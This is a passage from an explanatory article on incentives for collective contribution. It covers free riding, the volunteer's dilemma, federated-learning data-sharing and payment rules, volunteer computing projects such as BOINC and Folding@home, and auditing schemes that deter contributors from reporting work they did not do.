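The person who does the work is not always the one who could do it most cheaply. If Ben values the model four times as much as the others do, his target is 200 samples even at a cost of 0.01 each. He collects all 200, although Ana could have collected them for about a third less.

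Recruiting more people with the same ratio doesn't increase the total. A hundred people with equal costs would still collect only 100 samples, although the best total for the group would be 1,000. A larger crowd helps only if it brings in someone who values the result more or can produce it at lower cost.

Varian also finds that total work can fall when people decide in turn. If Ana goes first and commits to collecting nothing, the others will collect 100 samples, and she will keep 99 instead of 98.4. The pool shrinks from 125 samples to 100. A requester who asks for public pledges should therefore start with the people who have the least to gain, so that those with the most to gain cannot leave the work to people who have already refused it.

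The prediction that one person does everything relies on a constant cost per unit. If each extra sample costs a contributor more than the last, several people will contribute, but their total will still be less than what is best for the group.

### What a small reward changes

In the earlier example, where a unit of work costs 1 and is worth 0.3 to each of ten contributors, nobody contributes. Suppose the requester also shares a reward of 10 in proportion to work. Since each unit returns 0.3 to the person who does it, contributors behave as if it cost 0.7. The formula for proportional sharing gives a total of (10/0.7) × 9/10, or about 12.9 units, compared with 9 if contributors wanted only the money. Contributors who want the result therefore do more work for the same reward, but the amount still depends on the size of the reward.

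A reward can also help when people hold back because they expect others to. Azouvi and Hicks (2022), in *Decentralisation Conscious Players And System Reliability*, model people who care about how evenly a group shares the work, as users of a blockchain might if they don't want anyone to control it. Each person's benefit is

v · ln(total work / largest contribution),

where v measures how much they care. This benefit is zero if one person does everything and grows as the work becomes more evenly spread. If Ana and Ben each have a v of 100 and a cost of 1 per unit, any equal amount of work from 0 to 50 units each is an equilibrium. Neither has a reason to start alone, because working alone costs money and brings no benefit.

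If the requester adds a reward and shares it in proportion to work, it is no longer an equilibrium for both contributors to do nothing, because either one could collect the whole reward by doing a token amount of work. The same argument holds for any number of contributors, although Azouvi and Hicks work out the full set of equilibria with a reward only for the two-person case.

Their formula also shows that a small reward may rule out zero work but still allow a very small amount. With a reward of 10, Ana and Ben are in equilibrium whenever they do equal amounts above zero and below 52.5 units. They could each do 0.01 units indefinitely, because whoever did more would lose more from the uneven split than they gained in reward.

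### When one volunteer is enough

Some jobs need only one person, such as running the server that hands out a project's work. Suppose running the server costs that person 1, and the project is worth 10 to each contributor if the server is up. Each contributor would rather volunteer than go without the project, but doesn't need to if someone else certainly will. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann called this situation the volunteer's dilemma in 1985.

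There is an equilibrium in which one particular person volunteers and the others don't, but people who can't communicate have no way to agree on who that is. If they all behave alike, each volunteers with some probability p. A volunteer keeps 9 for certain. Someone who waits gets 10 unless all n − 1 others wait too. In equilibrium the two choices must be equally good, so

(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 1/10,

which is the cost divided by the benefit.

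| Group size | Chance that each person volunteers | Average number of volunteers | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 1% |
| 5 | 44% | 2.2 | 6% |
| 10 | 23% | 2.3 | 8% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 2.3 | 10% |

The figures for ten people match those for a contest with a prize of 100 and an entry cost of 10 because the equation is the same. A larger group is more likely to end up with no volunteer, but the risk never exceeds 10 percent. Each person's average payoff is 9 whether the group has two members or a hundred. If ten people could agree on one volunteer, their average payoff would be 9.9.

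The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that larger groups fall further short of providing what their members want. *Let George Do It* quotes this claim in its account of the volunteer's dilemma. In *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found in laboratory experiments that people volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. Contrary to the theory, however, larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer, because individual volunteering did not fall enough to offset the extra people.

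Team size had little effect on volunteering in a field experiment with more than 2,000 online workers. In *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2025), workers earned €0.90 for rating 30 online comments for hate speech, then were asked whether they would rate 30 more. If at least one member of a team agreed, everyone on the team received another €0.90. Between 51 and 55 percent volunteered in teams of 3, 30 and 300. At those rates, a team of three has no volunteer about one time in ten, while a team of 300 has more than 150 volunteers when only one is needed.

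The workers had understood the situation: about 93 percent could recall the size of their team, and in separate tests people volunteered more often when their bonus depended only on their own choice. Hillenbrand and colleagues think the purpose of the work mattered. When they told another group of workers that the extra ratings had no importance beyond the payment, team size did affect volunteering. Workers who expected others to volunteer were also more likely to volunteer themselves, the reverse of what the theory predicts. Organizers of a project with a worthwhile goal may therefore have to worry more about duplicated effort than about finding a volunteer.

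### When several people must take part

Other projects fail unless enough people join. Suppose a project needs at least five of its ten contributors to switch on their machines. Switching on costs 1, and if the project succeeds, each participant receives 1.50. If all ten take part, each gains 0.50, and anyone who dropped out would gain nothing. If nobody takes part, anyone who joined alone would lose 1. Full participation and no participation are therefore both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what contributors expect of one another.

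If success instead gives each of the ten people a benefit of 10, whether or not they helped, it is no longer an equilibrium for everybody to take part, because any one of them could switch off and still receive 10. In equilibrium, either nobody takes part or exactly five people do, and each of the five stays because the project would fail if they left. There are 252 possible groups of five, so people also have to work out which of them should join.

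Many blockchains have thresholds of this kind. *Blockchain Participation Games* (Chaidos, Kiayias and Markakis, 2023) models networks that randomly pick some participants for a task and need at least k of them to complete it. Ethereum, for example, needs a two-thirds majority vote from randomly chosen committees of at least 128 members. Participants pay to run the software whether or not the network picks them, and those it picks receive a reward if the task succeeds. The paper finds equilibria with very high participation when the reward falls within a range that depends on the cost of taking part and the chance of being picked.

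In their model, it is also an equilibrium for nobody to participate. They treat this as an artefact of the model, since real blockchains have many active users. That is reasonable for a network already running, but a new project starts with no participants and has to get past this equilibrium.

Zhang (2026), in *Blockchain Participation Games with Upfront Contribution Commitment*, calculates the smallest reward that makes full participation an equilibrium when people must reserve computing capacity before they know whether the network will pick them. Suppose each of ten people has an even chance of being picked, the task needs three of them, and success is worth 10 to everyone. Registering and reserving a machine costs each participant 1.

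With nine people, the task succeeds 91.0 percent of the time, and a tenth raises this to 94.5 percent. The improvement is worth 3.5 to the whole group but only 0.35 to the tenth person, who would therefore stay out without a reward. The requester has to make up the remaining 0.65, on average, for each of the ten, or about 6.5 in total. If it pays only people who were picked and did the work in a successful round, the reward must be

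(cost − value × increase in the chance of success) / chance of being picked in a successful round.

Here that is (1 − 10 × 0.035)/0.49, or about 1.32. Zhang proves that no reward conditional on success can support full participation at a lower average cost. The requester could spend part of the same amount on rewards for registering, but that might attract people who register and never reserve a machine.

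Paying only for work can cost the requester more than also paying for registration when some people are picked more often than others. In Zhang's example, one person has a one-third chance of being picked and the other has two-thirds. Registering costs each person 2 and reserving capacity costs 3. A reward for work alone would have to be 15 to bring in the person who is rarely picked, and it would overpay the other. Paying 3 for registering and 8 for work brings both in and lowers the requester's average cost from 15 to 12.67.

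Once everyone is taking part, no group can gain by leaving together. But if the task needs at least two people, a reward that depends on success cannot remove the equilibrium in which nobody takes part, because one person joining alone can't make the task succeed. A reward shared in proportion to work avoids this problem because a lone contributor collects all of it. Zhang suggests coordinating people's entry or paying for their preparation before the task succeeds. If the requester pays in advance and too few people join, the requester bears the loss.

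A reward can also rise gradually with total effort. In *Nash Equilibrium in Macro-Task Crowdsourcing Systems With Collective-Effort-Dependent Rewarding*, Xu, Chen and Szolnoki (2024) study large tasks whose reward follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the maximum. They find a single equilibrium, in which workers do more when the curve is steeper.

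Suppose ten workers split such a reward equally and a unit of work costs 1. If an extra unit raises the total reward by 5, the worker who does it receives only 0.50. On a steeper curve, where the unit adds 15, the worker receives 1.50 and has a reason to continue. But a curve that rises more steeply later is flatter at the start, so the first units earn less. In the extreme, the curve becomes a sharp threshold, and nobody contributing can again be an equilibrium. The model's single equilibrium therefore probably depends on its particular curve and costs.

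Having contributors act in stages can help when everyone's effort is essential. Varian shows that if two teams take turns building something like the flood wall, only the best of the many equilibria remains, because the first team knows that the second will match its height as long as the extra height is worth the cost.

### Giving less to people who contribute less

The ten people who pool data can discourage free riding without payments, because whoever trains the model can decide who receives it. *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* proposes giving each contributor a model whose quality depends on how much data they brought. The requester can make a weaker version by training on part of the data or adding noise.

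A person who collects no more samples than they would have alone receives a model trained only on their own data. Beyond that number, each extra sample improves their model just enough to make collecting it worthwhile, until they receive the full model. In the running example, each person would collect 100 samples alone, but the scheme leads each to collect about 195, or 1,949 in total. The threat of a weaker model is enough to make people contribute this much, so nobody receives one in equilibrium.

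The scheme maximises the amount of data rather than the contributors' net benefit. It collects six times the 316 samples that would be best for the ten. Each contributor's net benefit is only 98, the same as they would get alone, and less than the 98.9 they would average if they split the work of collecting 100 samples and all received the model. The extra value goes into making the model more accurate. A government might want this if it asks carmakers to pool driving data, since the public gains from safer cars.

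A requester who cares more about the contributors could use the same threat with a lower requirement. Suppose contributors receive the full model if they bring 32 samples, and otherwise receive one trained only on their own samples. All ten bring 32, and each keeps about 99.4, which is close to the most the group can achieve.

Withholding the model can also make projects possible that nobody would undertake alone. If a sample cost 30 instead of 0.01, a person working alone would lose money. Two samples, for example, would cost 60 and produce a model worth 50. Under the data-maximising scheme, ten people could collect about 32 samples in total, each spending about 97 for a model worth 97. It is still an equilibrium for nobody to contribute, because there is no pooled data to withhold until someone does. The requester can remove that equilibrium by committing to supply some data itself.

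*Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (2026) proposes a simpler rule for organisations that can't easily pay one another, in which each pair of contributors swaps samples one for one, up to the smaller of their two contributions. If the ten people each have 20 samples, anyone who drops to 19 loses one of their own and one from each of the nine others. Each person therefore has as much reason to keep contributing as the group does, up to about 32 samples each. But nobody gains by increasing their contribution first, because an extra sample that the others can't match brings no samples in return. Every equal amount from 10 to about 32 samples each is an equilibrium, and the lowest gives the same total of 100 as free riding. The proposal therefore has contributors report their costs and benefits, which nobody gains by misreporting, and puts the highest equilibrium into effect.

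These schemes fail if contributors can get the full model another way, for example because the requester publishes it. The scheme that offers weaker models also assumes that all samples are equally useful, that nobody submits fake ones, and that the requester knows or can verify everyone's costs, though a variant offers people a better deal in return for revealing them.

### Paying for what each person adds

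When contributors have different data, payments can reflect how much each person's data helps the others. A common measure is the Shapley value, the average amount a person adds to the group's total benefit over every order in which its members could join. In 2025, Murhekar and co-authors proposed a rule under which contributors pay one another so that each one's total benefit equals their Shapley value.

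Alkarmi, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design*, prove that this rule makes people contribute too much. The average includes orders in which a person joins early, when data is scarce and each sample is worth more. Contributors therefore get more credit for their last samples than those samples add to the full group. In the running example, each person would collect about 124 samples, or 1,245 in total, almost four times the best amount for the group.

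The rule can also leave some people worse off than if they had trained a model alone. This can happen when their data differs from other people's, partly because the payments don't account for their costs. In a simulation with three participants training a model to recognise handwritten digits, Alkarmi and colleagues found that some dropped out when data was moderately expensive.

Their alternative reimburses people for the cost of their data and charges them for the benefit they get from the pool. In the example, each person receives 0.01 for every sample they collect and pays 0.001 for each of the 316 samples in the pool. The two amounts cancel out when everyone is alike, so net payments occur only when people differ. The total number of samples is best for the group, and nobody does worse than they would alone, as long as no one's data harms anyone else's model.

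Contributors find the right prices by exchanging proposals for how much data each should supply and at what price. A formula ensures that nobody can influence the prices they face. Each person's data must be useful to at least three participants. Alkarmi and colleagues haven't yet developed a procedure for contributors to reach this equilibrium in practice.

The rules compare as follows for the ten people in the example:

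| Rule | Total samples | Average amount each person keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone receives the full model | 100 | 98.9 |
| Full model only for those who bring 32 samples | 320 | 99.4 |
| One-for-one exchange | 100 to 316 | 98.9 to 99.4 |
| Weaker models, set to collect the most data | 1,949 | 98.0 |
| Shapley payments | 1,245 | 98.7 |
| Reimburse costs and charge for benefits | 316 | 99.4 |

The amounts people keep differ little because the value of this model levels off quickly. They would differ more if data were expensive.

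Shapley values are also hard to calculate. An exact calculation requires measuring the model's performance with every possible combination of contributors, about a thousand for ten people and more than a million for twenty. *Rewarding the Heroes* (2026) notes that methods that sample only some combinations can still need thousands of evaluations.

A requester with its own money to spend has a simpler option. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) considers participants who each need a certain amount of useful data, and a planner who decides how much each should contribute and reimburses them for it. Participants then have no reason to misreport what they need. However, the planner must supply the money, which in the example would be only 3.16 for 316 samples but could be far more for medical records or recorded driving.

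Paying people for what they add can be wasteful when the project divides a sum of money instead of sharing a model. *Incentives and Efficiency in Uncertain Collaborative Environments* (Bachrach, Syrgkanis and Vojnović, 2013) studies people who spread their effort across several projects and split the value that each project produces. If each person has a fixed amount of time to spend and receives at least what their work adds to a project, the total value is at least half of the best possible. If people can put in as much effort as they like at a constant cost per unit, the outcome can get worse in proportion to the number of people. The machine owners who share a fixed 100 are an extreme case, because their combined costs use up more of the same reward as more of them join.

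### Whether the requester can check the data

The rules above all assume that the requester knows what it is receiving. If it doesn't, someone could satisfy the 32-sample rule by submitting one sample 32 times and get the full model for 0.01.

Ayyoubzadeh, Shahnazari and colleagues (2025), in *Designing DSIC Mechanisms for Data Sharing in the Era of Large Language Models*, propose an auction in which the buyer divides each seller's asking price by a quality score and by an estimate of how much the data would improve the model. It then buys from the sellers with the lowest results until its budget runs out. If one seller asks 10 for data with a quality score of 0.5 and another asks 12 for equally useful data with a score of 0.9, the buyer ranks the second seller higher. Each chosen seller receives the highest price at which the buyer would still have chosen them, so no seller gains by exaggerating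 their costs.

The quality score is the weaker part of the design. It comes from automatic measures of features such as cleanliness, variety and novelty. Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that sellers may manipulate the descriptions attached to their data to appear better. Honest prices don't prevent this, so the buyer also has to audit the data.

Contributors find it harder to cheat when their data is judged by its effect on a model, provided they can't see the test. Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, note that duplicated or noisy data can raise a contributor's measured value under existing schemes. They combine Shapley-style rewards with a score based on a validation set, which consists of separate examples that contributors don't know. For models that represent their uncertainty as probabilities, they prove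 that contributors then maximise their expected reward by submitting data that reflects what they really know. A requester without a validation set, or with too little money for the rewards, gets only weaker guarantees.

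## Why do people donate computing power without pay, and does payment help?

Volunteer computing is close to a pure free-rider problem. Everyone can benefit from the research whether or not they helped, and one home computer hardly changes when the results arrive. *BOINC* (Anderson, 2019), a paper on the software that most volunteer projects use to send out jobs, reports about 700,000 active devices across all volunteer computing, with a combined speed of 93 petaFLOPS (one petaFLOPS is a million billion operations a second). A large project runs at about 1 petaFLOPS, the output of roughly 7,500 average devices, so adding one more would finish a year's work about 70 minutes sooner.

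The owner of that device pays for the hardware, internet connection and electricity. A computer that draws an extra 100 watts all year uses about 880 more kilowatt-hours, which costs about $150 at 17 cents each, roughly the US household rate. A powerful graphics card can draw three times as much. Someone who considered just their own benefit would spend the $150 only if a year of the project's results were worth more than $1.1 million to them.

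Donating looks much more worthwhile when the benefit to others is counted. Anderson estimates that a project of this size costs its scientists about $100,000 a year, while the same computing on Amazon's cloud would cost $42 million. One volunteer's share is about $5,600 of computing for $150 of electricity. The cloud price comes from an early study, so the gap is smaller today, but a donated computer may still be worth more to a project than it costs its owner to run. However, a person who cares only that the research gets done would be just as happy if somebody else paid for it, so volunteers must also get something from taking part.

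Anderson adds that in cool climates the computer's heat warms the room, so the net energy cost may be zero. This is true for homes with plain electric heaters, but a heat pump usually supplies the same heat for much less.

### How many people volunteer

More than 5 million people signed up for SETI@home after it started in 1999. It had 178,000 active volunteers around 2010 and stopped sending out jobs in March 2020. By August 2026, all BOINC projects together had 25,314 active participants, about a seventh of SETI@home's figure from around 2010. They were running 130,853 computers, an average of about five each, so most of those who remain are probably enthusiasts.

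Total computing power has also fallen, even though home computers have become faster. *Powershare Mechanics* (2019) gives BOINC's speed in December 2018 as 27 petaFLOPS. In August 2026 it was 15.2, a drop of 44 percent. The closure of SETI@home accounts for some of this, but Anderson had already reported a gradual decline in volunteers. He blames the way BOINC works, because starting a project is a large investment with no guarantee that anyone will join, and volunteers tend to stay with the projects they know. In response, his team created Science United, where people choose a field of science and the software assigns their computers to projects. A new project can then count on some computing power before its founders spend any money.

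Volunteers were rare even before the decline. *Personal Volunteer Computing* (2018) estimates that they made up less than 0.005 percent of humanity, or under 400,000 people. Yet Anderson cites studies suggesting that 5 to 10 percent of people who learn about volunteer computing take part. If both figures are right, either very few people had heard of it or most of those who joined soon left.

Folding@home's surge in 2020 suggests that publicity matters a great deal. When the project began studying the virus that causes COVID-19, its computing power rose to 2.4 exaFLOPS, or 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. According to *GPT@home*, an article by Gensyn, a company that builds decentralised networks for AI, this power came from 2 million devices and was fifteen times that of the largest supercomputer at the time. It was also about 160 times what all BOINC projects supply now.

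In March 2020, people signed up for Folding@home so fast that its servers ran short of jobs and many machines sat idle. The equations for paid work cannot explain this surge. The project still paid nothing, volunteers still had to pay for electricity, and each computer's share of the work shrank as others joined, which should have discouraged newcomers. But the news had told millions of people that the project existed, nearly everyone wanted the same result, and many people were stuck at home with an unused computer. We can't tell from the surge how much each of these mattered, because they all happened at once.

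Most of the new volunteers later left, and the project's computing power fell to a small fraction of its peak. News of an emergency can bring people in quickly, but a project needs other ways to keep them, and it gains little from a rush of volunteers if it has no work ready for them.

### What motivates volunteers

In *Scientists@Home*, Nov, Arazy and Anderson (2014) surveyed volunteers who had been active on BOINC in the previous three months. They invited 4,954 of them at random and received 1,202 usable responses. The respondents were 43 years old on average, and 94 percent were men. They rated the importance of different motives from 1 to 7 and said whether they intended to contribute more.

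| Motive | Average importance | Correlation with intending to contribute more |
|---|---|---|
| The project's goals | 6.3 | 0.20 |
| Enjoyment | 5.5 | 0.41 |
| What friends, family and colleagues think | 4.1 | 0.33 |
| Reputation among volunteers | 3.0 | 0.39 |

Volunteers rated reputation lowest, but it was almost the best predictor of who planned to do more. The project's goals had the highest rating but the weakest correlation with plans to do more. Nearly all volunteers rate the goals highly, so the goals can't explain much of the difference between volunteers, though they may explain why these people joined. All the factors together accounted for 31 percent of the variation in people's intentions.

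The survey measured intentions, which are a weak substitute for behaviour, and it left out people who had never joined or had already left. An earlier study by Nov, Anderson and Arazy compared the answers of 274 randomly chosen SETI@home volunteers with the computing they had contributed. Nov and colleagues report that people contributed more if they belonged to a team or wanted personal benefits such as learning. Heavy contributors may also be more likely to join a team, so joining one need not be the cause.

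In a study of SETI@home by Holohan and Garg, volunteers named helping science, reputation and technical knowledge as their main reasons for taking part, and gave teams only secondary importance. Some volunteers in this field distinguish between an "official" reason, helping research, and an "unofficial" one, beating other people's scores.

*Patterns of Participation and Motivation in Folding@home* describes "overclockers", who care most about scores. They build computers, push them beyond their normal speed, and use Folding@home to test them and compete over who can complete the most work. They contribute a significant share of the project's computing. Many join to learn about hardware and earn points, and some come to care more about the science after learning what the project has produced.

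Motives may matter differently when volunteers supply judgement instead of computing power. Nov and colleagues also studied Stardust@home, whose volunteers search microscope images for tracks of interstellar dust. Among the 69 people whose accuracy they could measure over the following year, those who cared more about the project's goals found a larger share of the tracks (a correlation of 0.38), but enjoyment was unrelated to accuracy (−0.02). People who enjoyed the task more did plan to look at more images. The sample is small, but it suggests that making a task more fun may increase the amount of work without improving its quality.

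### How credit works

BOINC projects reward volunteers with credit, a score that estimates how much computing each person has done. One unit of credit is 1/200 of a day's work on a reference computer that performs a billion operations a second. If Ana's computer performs 20 billion operations a second and works for half a day, she earns 20 × 0.5 × 200 = 2,000 units. Projects grant credit only for results that pass their checks.

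Measuring the work is hard because programs use different hardware with different efficiency. Suppose the same job takes ten hours on Ana's processor, which can do at most 20 billion operations a second, and one hour on Ben's graphics card, which can do 2,000 billion. Multiplying time by top speed would give Ben ten times as much credit for the same job. The server therefore compares the average claim for each version of the program and scales Ben's down to match the most efficient version. It also adjusts for computers that run a version less efficiently than others do. If two people's computers process the same job as a check, both receive the same credit.

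Credit also has to be comparable across projects. If one project granted twice as much credit per hour as the others, people who compete for points would have a reason to move there, regardless of how useful its research was. Other projects could respond by raising their own rates, and no budget would limit them because points cost nothing to create. Volunteers have disputed the amounts that some projects grant.

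A common credit scale makes it easier for new projects to recruit. Anderson writes that in BOINC's early years, people who had built up credit on one project were reluctant to add another where they would start from zero. BOINC then began adding up each volunteer's credit across all projects, and independent websites now publish rankings for people, computers and teams.

Credit resembles pay per unit, since Ana's points don't depend on what anyone else does. Her rank depends on other contributors' credit too, so it works like a contest. Rankings by total credit favour people who joined years ago, which gives newcomers little reason to compete. BOINC therefore also keeps a recent average that gives less weight to older work, so a newcomer with fast machines can rise quickly.

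### When a larger group makes people do more

If volunteers care about recognition, a larger crowd may make them contribute more, because more people can notice what they do. Evidence for this comes from Chinese Wikipedia, which lost many of its readers and writers when the Chinese government blocked Wikipedia in mainland China in October 2005. People in Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and elsewhere could still edit.

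Zhang and Zhu (2011), in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, used the block as a natural experiment because it shrank the group without making it harder or easier for the remaining contributors to write. Those contributors cut their contributions by 42.8 percent on average, although they should have written more if people hold back because others will do the work. Zhang and Zhu conclude that contributors enjoy social benefits that grow with both their own work and the size of the group. People who valued those benefits more also cut back more, which supports this conclusion. HKUST (2011), the Hong Kong university where Zhang worked, notes that free-riding theory had been unable to explain why people contribute when the pool has millions of members.

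Contributors who work for appreciation do more as their audience grows, whereas those who compete in a crowd under proportional sharing do less as the crowd grows. Suppose each unit of work brings a contributor appreciation worth 0.01 for every person who might see it, and the effort each extra unit takes, measured on the same scale, rises steadily from near zero to 1 at the ninth. With an audience of 100, an extra unit is worth 1, so the contributor does 9 units. With an audience of 57, an extra unit is worth 0.57, so the contributor does about 5.

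Besides appreciation, another possible explanation is that losing the mainland writers left the rest with less to respond to, since Wikipedia's writers also correct and extend one another's articles. That would matter less in volunteer computing, where each job is independent of the others. Nobody reads a finished BOINC job either, so an audience can affect volunteers only through things like rankings, teams and message boards. If an audience does affect them, BOINC's decline may have made staying less appealing.

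### Does payment drive out goodwill?

Several economists and psychologists have argued that a small payment can make volunteers contribute less. The best-known evidence comes from Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000). In one experiment, students answered 50 questions from an IQ test. Those who received no payment per question answered 28 correctly on average, those who received a very small amount answered 23, and those who received ten or thirty times that amount answered about 34. In a second experiment, schoolchildren collected donations for charity from door to door. Children who kept 1 percent of what they raised collected much less than unpaid children, and those who kept 10 percent collected slightly less than unpaid children.

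Suppose a unit of work costs Ana 1, and she gets satisfaction worth 1.20 from giving it, so she volunteers. The project then offers her 0.10 per unit. If she starts to see the work as a badly paid job, her satisfaction might fall to 0.70. She would then get only 0.80 in total for work that costs her 1, so she would stop. The project would have to pay her more than 0.30 per unit to get the work she used to do for free.

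Whether rewards reduce goodwill depends on the setting. Nov and colleagues report substantial evidence that rewards can either weaken or strengthen people's own motivation. Rewards tend to weaken it when they feel like a means of control, and can strengthen it when people feel trusted and share the organisation's aims. In their BOINC survey, volunteers who cared more about reputation also enjoyed taking part slightly more (a correlation of 0.23), so recognition doesn't seem to reduce enjoyment, though the same may not be true of money.

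Blood donation gives a more direct test of material rewards. Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, in *Will There Be Blood?* (2012), studied nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and ran a field experiment. Rewards such as gift cards attracted more donors, and the increase was larger when the rewards were more valuable. But a substantial part of the increase came from people who would otherwise have donated at a neighbouring drive. Higher prizes on Taskcn may also have drawn participants away from other tasks.

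### What Gridcoin shows

Gridcoin, a cryptocurrency that Rob Halförd created in 2013, pays people for BOINC work in newly issued coins. Each approved project receives an equal part of the new coins, and contributors split that part in proportion to their recent credit on the project. If 100 coins a day go to two projects and one has 90 units of work while the other has 10, a unit earns 0.56 coins on the first and 5 on the second. People who want coins will move to the second project until a unit earns the same on both, so the rule sends computing power to neglected projects. A project can't attract more computing power by granting credit generously, because only each person's share of the project's credit counts.

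*Powershare Mechanics* reports that by December 2018 Gridcoin's team was the largest on BOINC, with 3,019 active users who supplied more than a quarter of BOINC's computing power. On average, each supplied over 2 trillion operations a second, nearly four times the average for BOINC participants in 2026. Payment did not keep heavy contributors away. But at the time, people had to join the Gridcoin team to receive coins, so some of these users were probably existing volunteers who had switched teams to be paid for work they were already doing. The figures don't show how much computing the coins added, or whether any unpaid volunteers lost interest because others were being paid.

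Gridcoin did not reverse BOINC's decline either, since the total fell after 2018 while the coins were still available. The payment's value depends on the coin's price, which the projects don't control. A better test would offer payment to some volunteers at random and compare how long paid and unpaid volunteers stayed. Nov and colleagues noted in 2014 that nobody had studied such effects in citizen science.

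A project can also offer a chance of a large prize instead of a small regular payment. Charity Engine, which runs on BOINC, enters people in prize draws according to the computing power they supply. The companies that buy the computing time fund the prizes. The average payoff is the same as under proportional sharing, but a chance of a large prize may feel less like a poor wage than a small regular payment does.

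### An unpaid project to train an AI model

CrowdGPT, which appeared in 2026, asks volunteers to train a language model together on their own computers. Its first model, described on the page *Crowd-v1*, has about 658 million parameters. The weights start as random numbers, so the model can't produce sensible text until volunteers have trained it. CrowdGPT promises them an open model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell it. The page doesn't mention payment, credit or rankings.

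Because anyone can download the model, CrowdGPT can't discourage free riding by giving a weaker version to people who contribute less. The model is also unlikely to be worth much to an individual volunteer, because the Qwen3 family already includes a free, fully trained model of about the same size. People probably join because they want to help build a model in the open or learn how training works. In August 2026, before any large public response, CrowdGPT showed 712 downloads of the untrained weights over the previous month.

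## How can a project avoid paying for work that was not done?

A project that pays for reported work gives contributors a reason to report work they haven't done. Suppose again that ten contributors share 100 a day and do 9 units each, which leaves each of them 1 after costs. If Ben leaves his machine off and still reports 9 units, he keeps all 10. If he reports 90, he collects about 53, and everyone else's pay falls from 10 to 5.26 for work that costs 9. Inventing units costs him nothing, so he can report enough to push the reward per unit below the cost of doing one, and the honest contributors will leave.

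According to *SETI@home* (2025), the project team's account of its methods, some volunteers hacked the system to get credit for jobs they had not run, even though the credit was only points. Mining pools largely avoid false reports because each share a miner submits proves the work behind it and takes a single calculation to check. Most useful computing is harder to check. Lin and Zhang (2026) point out in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* that checking an AI model's answer takes about as much computing as producing it. Checking every answer would therefore roughly double what a requester pays.

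### How often to check

Occasional audits can be enough. Let W be the wage for a task, c the cost of doing it, P the fine for a false result and q the chance that the requester audits it. An honest contributor keeps W − c. Someone who makes up an answer keeps W if nobody audits it and pays P if somebody does, which averages (1 − q)W − qP. Honesty pays at least as well if

c ≤ q(W + P).

With a wage of 10, a task cost of 4 and no fine, the requester has to audit 40 percent of tasks. With a fine of 30, auditing 10 percent is enough. If an audit also costs 4, the fine cuts auditing costs from 1.60 to 0.40 per task.

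A project must audit more reports when honest work earns little profit. In the shared-reward example, each contributor collects 10 for work that costs 9. Without a fine, the requester must audit 90 percent of the reports to deter Ben from claiming his 9 units without doing the work, and 98 percent to deter him from falsely claiming 90.

A fine is hard to collect from an anonymous contributor who can leave. The requester could ask for a deposit, but that would exclude people with little money. Lin and Zhang propose holding back earnings instead. If a contributor does ten tasks a day at a wage of 10 and the requester releases each payment after a week, the contributor always has about 700 at stake. To deter cheating that saves 4 a task, the requester needs to audit only 0.6 percent of tasks, or about one every seventeen days. A contributor who does a hundred tasks a day has ten times as much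 at stake, so one audit every seventeen days is still enough.

Lin and Zhang make the more cautious assumptions that a cheater saves the whole wage, audits catch 90 percent of cheats, and the requester audits twice as often as necessary. Under these assumptions, the requester audits a contributor once every three days, whether the contributor does 200 jobs a day or 20,000. Newcomers have nothing at stake yet, so the requester always audits their first job and audits later ones less often. A newcomer goes through about 16 to 26 audits in total before the held-back earnings reach their full amount. These figures come from a model that assumes auditors never collude with contributors.

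### Giving the same task to several people

Volunteer projects usually rely on replication, giving the same job to several contributors and comparing the results. BOINC sends each job to two unrelated computers and, if their results differ, to more until enough results match. *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013) describes a project that required three matching results in its first year and two after that, always from different volunteers.

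Replication at least halves a project's capacity. BOINC therefore has an option that counts how many results in a row from each computer have passed, and only occasionally duplicates jobs sent to reliable computers. Anderson reports that this removes most of the extra computing. Replication also catches accidental errors, such as those from an overheated processor, which no fine can deter. Replication works poorly when one answer is nearly always right. For example, someone checking whether large numbers are prime could answer "no" every time and usually get credit.

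When contributors are paid, replication can make honesty depend on what everyone else does. Fernández Anta, Georgiou and Mosteiro (2013), in *Algorithmic Mechanisms for Reliable Internet-based Computing under Collusion*, study a requester who gives a task to an odd number of contributors and sometimes audits the answers. One of their payment rules accepts the majority's answer in unaudited rounds and pays only the majority. They assume the worst case, in which all cheaters give the same wrong answer. With a wage of 10, a cost of 4 and no audits, each contributor's payoff is:

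| What most of the others do | Payoff from honest work | Payoff from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Work honestly | 6 | 0 |
| Cheat | −4 | 10 |

Everyone does best by joining the majority, so it is an equilibrium for all to be honest and also for all to cheat. To rule out the second, the requester must audit often enough that honesty pays even among cheats, which requires

q > (W + c)/(2W + P).

The threshold is 70 percent without a fine and 28 percent with a fine of 30. If the requester pays everyone in unaudited rounds regardless of their answers, the threshold falls to 40 percent without the fine and 10 percent with it, the same as for one contributor working alone.

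Cheats who act separately will rarely invent the same wrong answer, so the bad equilibrium, in which they agree on one, needs some coordination, such as a shared piece of hacked software. One person with many accounts can coordinate easily. If the server picks three accounts at random for each task, someone who controls a tenth of the accounts will have a majority in 2.8 percent of tasks, and someone who controls half will have a majority in 50 percent.

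Fernández Anta and colleagues find that a requester who needs the right answer and can choose the number of contributors does best to give each task to one person and audit occasionally. They assume that volunteers lose nothing by running a task and value the credit, so any chance of an audit, however small, is enough to make them do the work. The requester gives credit only for results it has checked, which also keeps down the cost of giving credit.

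This advice leaves out some problems that volunteer projects face. Volunteers do pay for electricity, and the model ignores hardware faults. Volunteers who care about credit would also get very little of it under this advice, and in the BOINC survey, reputation was one of the better predictors of who planned to contribute more. BOINC replicates a new computer's jobs and later only spot-checks them, which seems a better fit for volunteer projects.

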